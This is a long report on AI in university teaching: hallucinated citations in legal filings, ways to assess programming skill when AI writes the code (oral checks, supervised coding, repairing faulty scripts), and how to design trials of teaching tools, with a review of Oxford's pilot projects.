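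Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main worldwide list of such cases. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the UK, which reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he provisionally attributes 64% of them to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

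The worldwide count is falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He thinks this is mainly because AI models and tools have improved. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", which is fair given how many documents courts receive.

But a count of court decisions is a poor measure of how often AI gets the law wrong. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly covers decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Someone has to notice an error before it can be counted, and a real case cited for the wrong point is harder to notice than an invented one. If AI now invents fewer cases but still misdescribes real ones, the count could fall faster than the number of errors.

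### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The measured hallucination rates are already rather old. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These were specialist products, not ordinary chatbots, and they used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of real legal documents and then writes an answer based on what it finds. This makes the software less likely to invent a case, but it can still pick the wrong case or misread a relevant one.

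The newest evidence describes the remaining errors but gives no rate to compare with those figures. Hicks summarises a 2026 test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which models wrote legal briefs using real American case law. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. It would be wrong to tell students either that today's tools fail a third of the time or that the problem has been solved.

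The last two errors in Harvey's test would get through all five checks, because a brief's argument can harm the client even when every authority it cites is sound. Hicks says that catching such mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. In a mock supervision, they would come up only if the supervisor asked what the memo had left out.

Invented references are also a problem outside law. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Students in a history or biology supervision could use the first two checks almost unchanged, searching a library catalogue instead of a database of judgments.

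### Whether better tools will make the exercise obsolete

If AI models keep improving, students may be learning to find errors that will soon disappear. Software can already do the first check and much of the second. In the United States, the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million on record. It can also connect an AI assistant to its database so that the assistant looks up real cases. AI may also become better than a tired trainee at judging whether a paragraph supports a claim. A toolkit devoted mostly to searching for names could be out of date within a year or two.

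But such predictions have been wrong before. When Lee began writing about these cases in February 2025, he knew of two or three in the UK, and he expected the technology to have largely solved the problem by now. Rare errors are also easy to miss, because the people checking for them get used to finding nothing. If a tool gets one authority in 200 wrong, a firm that files 500 documents a year with 20 authorities in each would still have about 50 bad authorities to catch every year.

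Lawyers must check AI-generated research however low the error rate is. The High Court compared relying on AI research with relying on the work of a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister. A lawyer is responsible for a trainee's work even if the trainee is excellent. The same applies to work from other people. Al-Haroun's solicitor had trusted his client, and the law centre in *Ayinde* had trusted its barrister. In America, lawyers should also check the other side's citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

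A lawyer who has to answer for a piece of research must be able to judge it. The man whom the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off said that he "simply did not have the expertise to verify the AI output", but the tribunal did not accept this as an excuse. Courts might one day accept a check by reliable software as enough, and lawyers would then need the skill less often. But long before chatbots, law students had to learn to read a judgment closely, work out what it decided and defend that reading against someone who disagreed. A mock supervision would give them practice in all three even if every citation in the memo were correct.

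## Assessing programming skills, and the projects in economics and genomic medicine

The last two of the six projects are in economics and genomic medicine, which both depend on data analysis done with code. Economists use code to study surveys and tax records. Genomic medicine uses patients' genetic information to diagnose and treat disease, and a person's genome is far too long to read without software. When AI writes the analysis, the code can run and produce a reasonable-looking number even if the analysis is wrong. Students who doubt the result often have no record to check it against, as a law student would with a citation.

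ai@cam says in its introduction to the six projects that they include new approaches to assessing programming skills. It also mentions teaching that helps students "retain responsibility for decisions made with AI assistance". The architecture, law, physics and psychology projects don't assess programming, so that work must belong to economics, genomic medicine or both. The work on responsibility could belong to either of them too, although Nestor's law project has a similar aim.

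AI agents can now complete most of the coding exercises that universities set, writing a program, running it and fixing its errors with little help. Automated tests can still check whether a program works, but passing them no longer shows that the student understands the program.

### A script that runs and misleads

Suppose an economics class gets data on 1,000 people who were looking for work. A randomly chosen half took a training course, and a survey a year later asked everyone about their weekly earnings. A student asks an AI to compare the two groups' average earnings. The AI's script runs without an error and reports £480 for people who took the course and £500 for people who didn't, so the course seems to have lowered average earnings by £20 a week.

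The script has left out everyone whose earnings are blank, without giving a warning. Pandas, the usual Python software for tables of data, does this by default when it calculates an average.

| | Took the course | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 500 | 500 |
| People with blank earnings | 50 | 150 |
| Average, leaving out blanks | £480 | £500 |
| Average, counting blanks as zero | £432 | £350 |

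If a blank means the person had no job and earned nothing, the course raised average earnings by £82 a week. If it means the person refused to answer, counting it as zero is also wrong, and the student needs another way to handle the missing figure. The code doesn't show what a blank means, so the student has to read the questionnaire.

This one task involves at least six skills, and a student may have some without the others:

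- writing the lines that calculate the averages, without help;
- reading the script and seeing that the averaging step skips blanks;
- finding the fault, perhaps by noticing that 200 people have vanished;
- specifying the task, by telling the AI in advance what a blank means;
- testing the result, for instance on a made-up table of four people whose average the student already knows;
- judging whether the comparison answers the question about the course.

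A department has to decide which programming skills it cares about before it chooses an assessment. An economics department might reasonably tolerate students forgetting where the brackets go, but not failing to notice that a fifth of their data has disappeared.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops programmers from learning a new tool. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and writing code to fetch records and handle missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant based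 on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete answers.

Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, covering concepts, reading code and debugging. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01), about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

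The gap was widest on the debugging questions. While doing the tasks, the typical person without AI ran into three errors, and the typical person with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at debugging because they had to fix more errors themselves. This is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned in advance to compare types of question.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

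| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
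| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so better programmers may have asked better questions. But the table shows why submitted code is poor evidence of programming skill. The two people who scored 86% and the four who scored 39% all let the AI write their code, and they differed mainly in what they asked afterwards. An examiner who saw only the finished programs would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

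The experiment lasted about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could. Students who expect an examination have more reason to learn. On the other hand, a chat assistant still requires people to work out what to ask, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that work more independently to harm learning more. They carried out the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI for coding, so the result does not favour the sponsor's commercial interest.

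*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern among students. The 29 who had AI averaged 89% on a coding assessment, against 69% for the 26 who didn't, and took 16 minutes instead of 24. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later check, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. A student who can't recall any of a program will probably struggle to explain it to an examiner, although remembering code is not the same as understanding it, and good programmers often forget their own.

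Anyone who combines such studies has to check whether students could use AI in the final exam, because a good mark in an exam with AI shows only how well a student performs with its help. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) includes some exams that allowed AI and others that didn't. It also rates several of its studies as having a high or critical risk of bias.

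There is disagreement about whether students still need to write code themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less as AI improves, and they left code writing out of their quiz. Yet participants who wrote more of their own code made more errors, and seem to have learned to find faults as a result. Writing code may therefore be worth practising even for students who will never do it at work, just as people who will always have a calculator still learn arithmetic. This would be a reason to keep it in the weekly problem sheets, though not necessarily in the examination.

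### Comparing the methods

No single assessment covers all six skills. The main options have different costs, and each misses something that another would find.

| Method | What it shows best | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding without AI | Writing short programs | A room, secure computers and an invigilator | How students manage a large project or direct an AI |
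| Oral check | Whether students can explain their choices | Staff time for each student | Anything the examiner doesn't ask about |
| Changing one's own code on request | Whether students know their way around their program | A supervised session, and separate marking for each project | Whether the original analysis made sense |
| Repairing faulty AI code | Finding and testing for faults | Preparing a realistic fault | Whether students look for faults without a prompt |
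| Record of the working process | What students tried and what they asked the AI | Reading time, and students' privacy | What students understood |
| Open project with AI allowed | Specifying, testing and judging an analysis | Long reports to mark | What students can do without AI |

#### Supervised coding

Supervised coding measures unaided skill in a large class with the least staff time. One invigilator can watch 40 students for two hours, and software can mark much of the work. In the earnings task, a student might write the one-line average from memory and leave out the blanks, as the AI did. The examiner would then see that the student had never learned what the software does with missing data.

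The supervision matters because Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. After more explicit warnings, about 25% still did. The problem stopped only when they moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Cambridge students have much more to lose by cheating than paid online participants, so these rates may not carry over, but telling students not to use AI at home is clearly weak protection.

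A test without AI can also measure the wrong thing. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, only 60% of the people without AI finished both tasks in 35 minutes, compared with 90% of those with it. In the recordings, several of them struggled with details of Python that had nothing to do with Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details to the main study. A Cambridge examiner could provide similar hints on a printed reference sheet. An economics student who knows that the blanks matter should not lose most of the marks for forgetting how to count them in Python.

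#### Oral checks

In an oral check, a student talks an examiner through submitted work for a few minutes. The examiner could ask how many people the £500 average includes. A student who had looked at the data would say 350 and explain what happened to the other 150, while one who hadn't would probably say all 500. The examiner could then ask why the average leaves out 150 people, and some of the students who hadn't looked would work it out on the spot. They deserve credit for reading the code, but they submitted the result without checking it.

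Students can prepare by asking an AI what the examiner is likely to ask and learning its answers. The examiner can make this harder by asking for a prediction, such as what would happen to the average if one of the blanks became a zero. A student who understands the calculation will say that the average would fall, because the script would count one more person who earned nothing.

The obvious problem is time. Conversations with 40 students at 12 minutes each take 8 hours, or 16 staff hours with two examiners. Allowing three minutes between students for notes and late arrivals would raise this to 20 staff hours. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports that scale was the most consistent objection to oral assessment at a September 2026 workshop for computing teachers. A lecturer in the University of Manchester's *Case Studies* suspected that AI had written some of the submitted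 code and considered interviewing every student, but decided that the logistics were too difficult.

A department could save time by checking a random 10 of the 40 students, which takes 2 hours. But if four of the 40 don't understand their code, there is a 30% chance that the sample includes none of them. Random checks may still work as a deterrent, since every student has to prepare, though students will complain, with reason, if only those in the sample can lose marks. The department could also save time by having one examiner in the room and a second who marks recordings of 10 conversations. This takes 10 staff hours instead of 16 and still shows whether the two examiners agree.

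Cambridge has an advantage here, because its students already explain their work in supervisions, and a supervisor can ask about the missing people without needing an extra session. But supervisors are there to help students. If they had to report who couldn't answer, many would dislike it, and students would have good reason to hide what they didn't understand. It seems better to use supervisions for practice and have someone else do any formal check. This practice may be valuable in itself, since Shen and Tamkin cite a 2025 study by Kannam and colleagues that linked interviews about code to better learning.

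#### Whether oral checks are reliable and fair

A short oral check can give the wrong result because the examiner happens to ask about the wrong part of the program. Suppose a student can explain half of her program, and the examiner picks three questions at random and requires two good answers. She has a 50% chance of passing. With six questions and a pass mark of four, her chance falls to 34%, but checking the class takes 16 hours instead of 8. A student who can explain 80% of his program fails about one time in ten under either format. Failing him on that evidence alone would be harsh, so a poor oral check should probably lead to a second, longer one.

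Examiners also differ. One may give a hint after five seconds of silence while another waits for thirty. A shared list of questions, agreed hints and a simple marking scheme would reduce these differences. But the conversations last all day, and by the afternoon the students who went first will have told their friends the questions. Examiners could instead draw each student's questions from a larger set of similar difficulty.

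Oral checks can be unfair even when two examiners agree perfectly. Examiners can mark a written script anonymously but not a face-to-face exam, and both may mistake a stammer, an unfamiliar accent or nerves for ignorance. These concerns predate chatbots. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) cites earlier work on fairness in oral examinations for doctors, and *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of how oral exams in introductory programming affect underrepresented groups. A Cambridge team could at least let students point to lines of code or type a change instead of describing everything aloud. It should also compare the results with other evidence about the same students. If students who speak English as a second language repair code well but do badly when they talk about it, the oral format may be causing their poor results.

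Several groups now use AI as the examiner, which would remove most of the staff hours. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* describes exams by typed chat, which avoid some of the difficulties of speech but favour fast typists. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an exam in which separate AI agents question the student, review the code and give the grade. The data published with it list each student's oral score separately from the scores for code quality and automated tests. This is sensible, because a combined mark could hide the fact that a student who submitted excellent code couldn't explain any of it. But the researchers' institution asked them not to release the agents' instructions, so another university can't repeat the exam exactly. At Cambridge, an AI examiner would also conflict with the University's ban on examiners uploading students' work to generative AI tools.

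#### Changing code and repairing it

Teachers at the September workshop also discussed having students modify their own homework in real time. In the earnings task, the examiner might ask them to print the number of blanks in each group. This takes two or three lines, and a student who knows the script will quickly find where they go. A whole class can do it at once in a supervised room, so 40 students might need half an hour instead of 8 hours. But a vague instruction lets students avoid the hard part. Students asked only to print the number of blanks can do it perfectly without considering what a blank means, so the examiner should also ask for a sentence on whether the conclusion changes.

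Students' programs also differ in how easy they are to change. A careful student who wrote 200 lines may need longer than one who wrote 20, and an AI may have produced code so tangled that even a good programmer would struggle. Marks are easier to compare when every student repairs the same faulty script. The examiner could hand out the script that drops the blanks and ask students to check whether its conclusion is sound. The script runs without an error message, so students have to count the people before and after the calculation, or try a small table with a known answer.

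This method tests debugging, the skill in which AI users were weakest in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. As with the AI-written law memos, some of the scripts should be correct, and the faults should vary over the year so that students don't just look for missing values.

#### Records and open projects

Records of the working process can include saved versions of a program, keystrokes and conversations with an AI. They might show that a student asked what the blanks meant, read the questionnaire and changed the script, or that the student ignored the AI's warning about missing data. An examiner could learn a lot from either, but only by reading the record. At 15 minutes per student, a class of 40 would take 10 hours, which is longer than the oral checks take.

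These records are also easy to misread. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, nine people pasted the AI's code and nine others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. A log of steady typing may look like honest effort when the student is only copying. An agent can also produce a convincing series of drafts if a student asks for one. The records are probably more useful for preparing questions for an oral check than for marking. A team that collects them will need students' trust, and ai@cam makes the teams responsible for getting any ethics approval they need.

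Some universities prefer to let students use AI and assess what they do with it. Imperial College London's *Programming assessment using AI* describes a course for about 100 master's students. In one piece of individual coursework, worth half the module, students have ChatGPT write code for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations famous for chaotic behaviour, then criticise the code and improve it with better prompts. Imperial did not have to change the module's intended learning outcomes. But AI can now write the criticism as well, and a current model may make few mistakes for students to find in such a well-known problem. Analysing a messy survey with ambiguous blanks would be harder to leave to AI, since the answer depends partly on how someone collected the data.

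A computer science course at the University of Cambridge, separate from the six projects, asks groups of three or four to build part of a piece of software without AI, extend it with AI, and report on how the two ways of working compare. This gives students direct experience of both, but they know the software better by the second phase, so faster progress then may not be due to AI. Group work makes up 80% of the mark and an individual reflective diary the rest, so a student who let the others do the programming could still do rather well.

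Economics students are already learning to work like this. EC1B1 Python Coding Support's *Session 5 Summary* (2026) describes a session in which undergraduates at the London School of Economics wrote a file of standing instructions for an AI agent and practised checking the agent's work. In the earnings task, such a file could tell the agent never to drop a row without reporting it. A student who thinks of that instruction knows something important about data, even if they never write any Python. An examiner should still ask where the instruction came from, because students can copy these files from each other too.

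### Staying responsible for the decision

Whoever assesses the earnings task has to decide what the student should answer for. Economists have trusted statistical packages for decades and are not expected to inspect every line of the software that calculates an average. A student who had to understand all of it would never finish. But the student should answer for how the blanks are handled, because that decision depends on what happened in the survey, it changes the conclusion, and the student can check it. Even if the AI makes the decision without telling anyone, the student still presents the result to a class or a minister.

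The distinction is less clear than this. Default settings often contain important decisions, and a student who has never worked with data won't know there is a decision to make. Asking such a student to sign a statement accepting responsibility would achieve very little, because they would be promising to have checked something they didn't know existed. Students need enough practice with data to know where these choices tend to occur, which is one reason teaching responsibility can't replace teaching programming.

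Mistakes can do more harm in genomic medicine. A script might search patients' genetic data for a variant that causes an inherited heart condition. The laboratory got no reading at that position for one patient, so the entry is blank. The script treats the blank as "variant not found", and the patient receives a reassuring letter. The result should have been "unknown", and the patient needed another test. A student who had learned only to check that the script ran would miss the error. Counting the patients wouldn't reveal it either, because the script keeps everyone in the table.

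Teachers could have students practise taking responsibility for their analyses. With each one, a student would write down the two or three choices that mattered most, who or what made them, and what the conclusion would be if each had gone the other way. For the earnings data, this last step takes only a few minutes and shows that the result swings from a loss of £20 to a gain of £82. The student then has to go back to the questionnaire or admit that the data can't answer the question. Admitting this should earn good marks, because otherwise students will learn to sound certain, which AI makes easy.

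An AI can write this list of choices too, so someone has to question the student about it. Cambridge's master's course in genomic medicine may be well suited to this, since it has no written examination and, according to the University of Cambridge, some of its modules assess students through presentations, group discussions and role-play. A student could play the doctor who explains the blank result to a patient, while an examiner asks why the report doesn't read "not found".

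Economics teachers have started similar work. According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex Economics professor wins European innovation award*, Gabriella Cagliesi won a 2026 European Economic Association award for teaching that includes econometrics, the statistical side of economics, and has students question AI's answers. The award shows that other economists admire the approach, but not whether students learned more from it. To find out, a teacher could give students a new dataset some weeks later, with a different hidden problem and no reminder to look for one. For example, the earnings might be complete this time, but some people might have given a monthly figure instead of a weekly one. The students could use any AI they liked, and the teacher would see which of them noticed the problem.

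## Running a six-month teaching project and judging the result

Testing students on a new dataset might take an hour, but the result means little unless the team prepared for it months earlier. All six teams need much the same steps. They write down one question and one main outcome, such as the score on an unaided test in March. They get ethical approval and students' consent, and measure what students can already do. Then they make the change they want to try, test everyone without AI, and report what happened, including what failed.

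Choosing the outcome first matters because a team that measures many things will often find an apparent effect by luck. If the new method does nothing and the team uses ten independent measures, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The team can still report the other nine, as long as it says which one it chose beforehand. *AI-Driven Feedback Loops for Student Evaluation*, from Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning, describes how an Oxford team that spent six months trying to automate the analysis of course feedback began with ambitious goals and had to set clearer criteria midway.

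### Fitting the steps into the Cambridge year

A team that started in November could plan its work like this:

| When | Step | Where time is short |
|---|---|---|
| November to early January | Fix the question and outcome, apply for ethical approval, prepare materials | Students leave in early December |
| Mid-January | Get consent and run the baseline test | Both have to happen in the first week of term |
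| Late January to mid-March | Make the change | About six weeks remain between the tests |
| Mid-March | Test everyone without AI | Students have end-of-term deadlines |
| Late April | Test again, if possible | Examinations are close |
| May or June | Present the results | Marking and analysis compete with examining |

Ethical approval is probably the biggest risk to this plan. A committee may ask for revisions, and the psychology and physics teams have software to build in the same weeks. If approval comes three weeks into the January term, only about three weeks are left for the change itself. Students who have a supervision in the subject every fortnight would have only one or two in that time.

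Projects can't make up much lost time in the summer term, as several Oxford teams found. *Exploring AI-Human Triangulation for Research Reproducibility* reports that one team planned two student workshops on judging whether research is reproducible, but postponed the second because students were revising. Another team offered its *Voice Chatbot for Language Learning* to 15 learners of French in the middle of the summer term, and only two used it much. Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning describes both projects.

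A second test in late April would still be useful because it would show what students remember after a vacation of about five weeks, although some will have revised the material in between. If there is time for only one test, it is safer to hold it in March.

### What 60 students can show

Suppose a team randomly assigns 30 students to a new method and 30 to a comparison group. The smallest effect it has a good chance of detecting is about 0.72 standard deviations:

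2.8 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.72

The square root is the standard error, or how much the gap between two groups of 30 typically varies by chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance of passing that threshold. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power. At 80% power, one trial in five would miss a real effect of that size.

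If the standard deviation on the test is 10 marks, an effect of 0.72 is about 7 marks, enough to move an average student to the 76th percentile. Few teaching methods achieve that in six weeks. The trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled had an average effect of 0.19. With 30 students in each group, a team would have about an 11% chance of detecting an effect that small. For an 80% chance, it would need about 435 students in each group.

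With groups of 30, the measured gap has to be at least 0.51 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.19, any team that reports a significant benefit will have overstated it by a factor of more than two and a half. A university that heard only about the successful pilots would then greatly overestimate how much AI can help its students.

A null result is one that doesn't reach significance. Even if the two groups' average scores were identical, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the method could be very helpful or quite harmful. The team could reasonably say that it had probably ruled out a huge effect, but not that the method makes no difference.

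The baseline test improves the chance of detecting an effect with little extra work. If students' January and March scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the January scores removes about half of the variation between students. The smallest detectable effect then falls from 0.72 to 0.52, about the same improvement as recruiting nearly twice as many students. Dropouts make effects harder to detect. If ten students in each group miss the March test and the team has no baseline scores, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.72 to 0.89.

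### When supervisors get the tool

In the physics project, supervisors adopt the system, so all of a supervisor's students get it together. A hypothetical trial might have 10 supervisors in each group, each with six students, for a total of 60 students per group. Students who share a supervisor hear the same explanations, so their scores will tend to be alike. A second student from the same supervisor therefore adds less information than a student from a different one.

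The within-supervisor correlation measures this likeness. A value of 0.1 means that differences between supervisors account for a tenth of the variation in scores. The team divides the group's 60 students by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1, which is 1.5, and finds that the group is equivalent to 40 independent students. The detectable effect is then 2.8 × √(2/40), or about 0.63. The real figure would be slightly higher, because 20 supervisors are too few for this formula to be exact.

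| Each group | Students | Count as | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 students assigned individually | 30 | 30 | 0.72 |
| 10 supervisors with 6 students each | 60 | 40 | 0.63 |
| 10 supervisors with 12 students each | 120 | 57 | 0.52 |
| 20 supervisors with 6 students each | 120 | 80 | 0.44 |

The last two rows have the same number of students, but the trial with more supervisors is clearly better, so a team with a little spare money should spend it on recruiting supervisors. A team that ignored the grouping by supervisor would treat its 60 students as 60 independent results, and would too often credit the tool with an effect that came from a few good supervisors.

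### Asking students whether they learned

Asking students whether a tool helped is much easier than testing them, but most pupils in the reading trial by Kreijkes and colleagues misjudged whether it had helped.

Students can also contradict themselves. An Oxford team taught five foundation-year science students to use ChatGPT for practice and revision, and asked them several times how much AI tools helped them learn. According to *AI for Learning*, from Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning, the average rating out of 10 rose from below 7 to almost 8 over two workshops, but the individual answers average 6.8 both before the first workshop and in the last survey. In that survey, one student said they didn't feel they were learning, because ChatGPT "acts as the painkiller" and bypasses the effort. If the tables list the students in the same order throughout, as they seem to, this student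 also gave AI the highest rating of the five for helping them learn.

Ratings can't replace the test, but they can show that students find a tool confusing or annoying, and a tool that students hate won't last long.

A new tool can look better than it is, because students may pay it more attention in the first fortnight than they do later. It can also look worse, if they spend that fortnight learning how to use it. A six-week trial is too short to separate these effects from the tool's lasting effect. The team can at least count how often students use the tool each week, and be cautious about a good result if use has halved by March.

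### Volunteers and students who never log in

Students who volunteer for an AI project are probably keener on AI than their classmates, and perhaps keener on the subject too. If a team compared volunteers with everyone else, it would be measuring the effect of their enthusiasm as well as the tool's. It should recruit the volunteers first and then assign them to groups at random, so that the groups are similarly keen. The result would still apply only to students like those who volunteered. Results from the physics supervisors would be limited in the same way, since a supervisor who offers to try a recording system may already teach differently from one who refuses.

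Volunteers may be hard to find. The developer of Oxford's *Compsci Course Guide Chatbot*, described by Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning, tried several ways of recruiting testers and had the most success asking people in person at student events.

Some students who get a tool will never use it. Another Oxford team built a simulated patient, a voice program that lets medical students practise taking a history. *AI-assisted Simulated Patient for Clinical Communication Skills Training*, from Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning, reports that the team invited 15 students, of whom nine tried the program and seven returned the feedback form. Analysing only the nine would bring back the problem with volunteers, because those students chose themselves. The main analysis should compare all students in the groups to which they were assigned, whether or not they used the tool. This comparison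 shows what happens in practice when a department offers students the tool.

### Comparison students who use AI anyway

It is now hard to form a comparison group that doesn't use AI, because the Cambridge students in it can open ChatGPT whenever they like. In a survey of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates described in *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), 95% used AI in some form and 94% used it to support assessed work.

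The gap between the groups shrinks when some students don't use the tool they are offered and some in the comparison group use a similar one. Suppose a tool raises its users' scores by 0.5 standard deviations, but only 60% of the students offered it use it, and 40% of the comparison group get the same benefit from a chatbot of their own. The gap is then 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 standard deviations, and the team would need nearly 1,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 30 in each, the team would very probably report a null result even though the tool works well.

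The University of Bristol's institute for learning and teaching (BILT, 2026) faced this problem when it evaluated a pilot of a course chatbot. Three comparable course units did not have the chatbot, but many of their students already used ChatGPT and other tools. BILT therefore treated the pilot as a comparison between the official chatbot and whatever support students already had. Its evidence came from a survey of 197 students, records of 430 chatbot sessions and focus groups with 27 students.

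Bristol's comparison suits a department deciding whether to pay for a chatbot, but not a team studying whether AI weakens students' own skills, which needs some students to work without it. That team could have its comparison group practise in a supervised room, as the architecture team may have to do for its unaided designs. Otherwise, every team should ask both groups, anonymously, which AI tools they used and for what. The answers won't fix a diluted comparison, but they may explain a null result.

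### AI models that change during the project

A trial tests a particular AI model, and that model may change before March. Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning describes how the team behind the university's *Writing and Translation Feedback Tool* switched to a different language model because the first didn't give feedback in the format they wanted. That was sensible in a project meant to develop a tool, but a switch halfway through a trial would mean the team had tested two tools for three weeks each.

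If a company lets customers choose a fixed version of its model, the team should choose one in January and keep it until the test, even if a better one comes out in February. The team can't prevent a change if the company withdraws that version or if the team uses an ordinary chatbot website, but it can record the date of the change and compare what students did before and after.

The team should also save a sample of students' questions and the AI's answers, with the students' permission. At the end of the project, someone could put the same questions to the newest model. If a Socratic coach gave away the answer in a fifth of conversations in February and the new model almost never does, the February result is probably too pessimistic. This test takes an afternoon and gives colleagues some idea of how quickly the findings are going out of date, though it can't show that students would learn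 more from the new model.

### Students who don't get the tool

Fairness between students was one of ai@cam's criteria for choosing the projects, but a random trial gives only some students the tool. This is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps. In the Turkish mathematics trial, the pupils who got the plain chatbot ended up worse off. Unequal access is much harder to defend when the work counts towards a degree, so the teams have good reason to keep their trials to formative work.

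The *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, recommends that universities give all students access to AI tools that are necessary or advantageous for a course or its assessment. A team can't know whether its tool is advantageous until the trial is over. But if the March test shows a clear benefit, the comparison group should get the tool before the summer examinations, even if this spoils the second test in April.

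Delayed access of this kind is one remedy. Another is to swap the groups halfway through term, as with counterbalanced design tasks in architecture. Swapping also lets the trial detect smaller effects. With 60 students and a correlation of 0.5 between each student's scores in the two halves, the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.72 to about 0.36.

As in architecture, the effect of the first half can carry over into the second and distort the result. Suppose a coach raises scores by 0.4 and the gain lasts. After the first half, the group that started with the coach is 0.4 ahead. After the second, the other group has caught up, so the gap is zero. The team would average the two and report an effect of 0.2, half the true size. Swapping therefore suits a tool whose benefit ends when people stop using it, such as one that saves supervisors preparation time. It is a poor choice for the psychology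 team's coach, which is supposed to have a lasting effect.

Students who object to AI also need an alternative. In the Oxford voice chatbot project, objectors could do the same exercises without AI, but this gave them no chance to speak. They could have practised speaking with each other in pairs.

The Oxford foundation-year team had wanted to compare free and paid AI models because the difference might affect equality between students, but could use only ChatGPT. A Cambridge team should give everyone in the same group the same version of an AI tool, or differences in the group's results may partly reflect who pays for a subscription.

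### What Oxford's 12 projects found

The closest precedent for the Cambridge programme is Oxford's *AI Teaching and Learning Exploratory Fund*, run by Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning with the university's AI and Machine Learning Competency Centre. The two centres launched it in summer 2024 and gave 12 projects expertise and technical resources in 2024–25. Each team had to produce a final report and digital materials, and the teams presented their findings at a forum in July 2025.

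Four of the projects mainly dealt with administration or helped staff prepare materials. The other eight gave students something to learn with. *Projects supported through AI Teaching and Learning Exploratory Fund*, from Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning, links to each team's findings.

| Tool | Who tried it | Evidence about students |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on translations into German | First- and second-year students | Questionnaire, in which all said it improved their translations |
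| Guide to history reading lists | Students, librarians and staff | Comments |
| Podcasts made from research papers | Master's students in three journal clubs | Average rating of 4 out of 5 |
| Simulated patient | 9 of 15 students invited | Seven usability ratings, averaging 75% |
| Training and guide for using ChatGPT | 5 foundation-year students | Ratings of helpfulness and confidence |
| Voice chatbot for French | 15 learners, of whom 2 used it more than the rest | Comments and the tutor's observations |
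| Prompts for discussion between disciplines | A limited number of postgraduates | Comments |
| Tool for checking whether research is reproducible | Students at one workshop | Comments |

None of the 12 teams appears to have used a comparison group or tested what students could do afterwards without the tool. The simulated patient team says it did not formally assess whether the program improves communication skills, and recommends against using the program in examinations that count.

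Half of these eight teams also had trouble with timing or attendance. Two had projects that overlapped with examinations. The team behind *AIID (Artificial Intelligence for Interdisciplinary Discussion)*, described by Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning, finished its platform when many master's students had left for fieldwork or were writing dissertations. The podcast team held optional sessions during a research period, and few students came. *pAIpercast*, from the same centre, suggests making such sessions compulsory.

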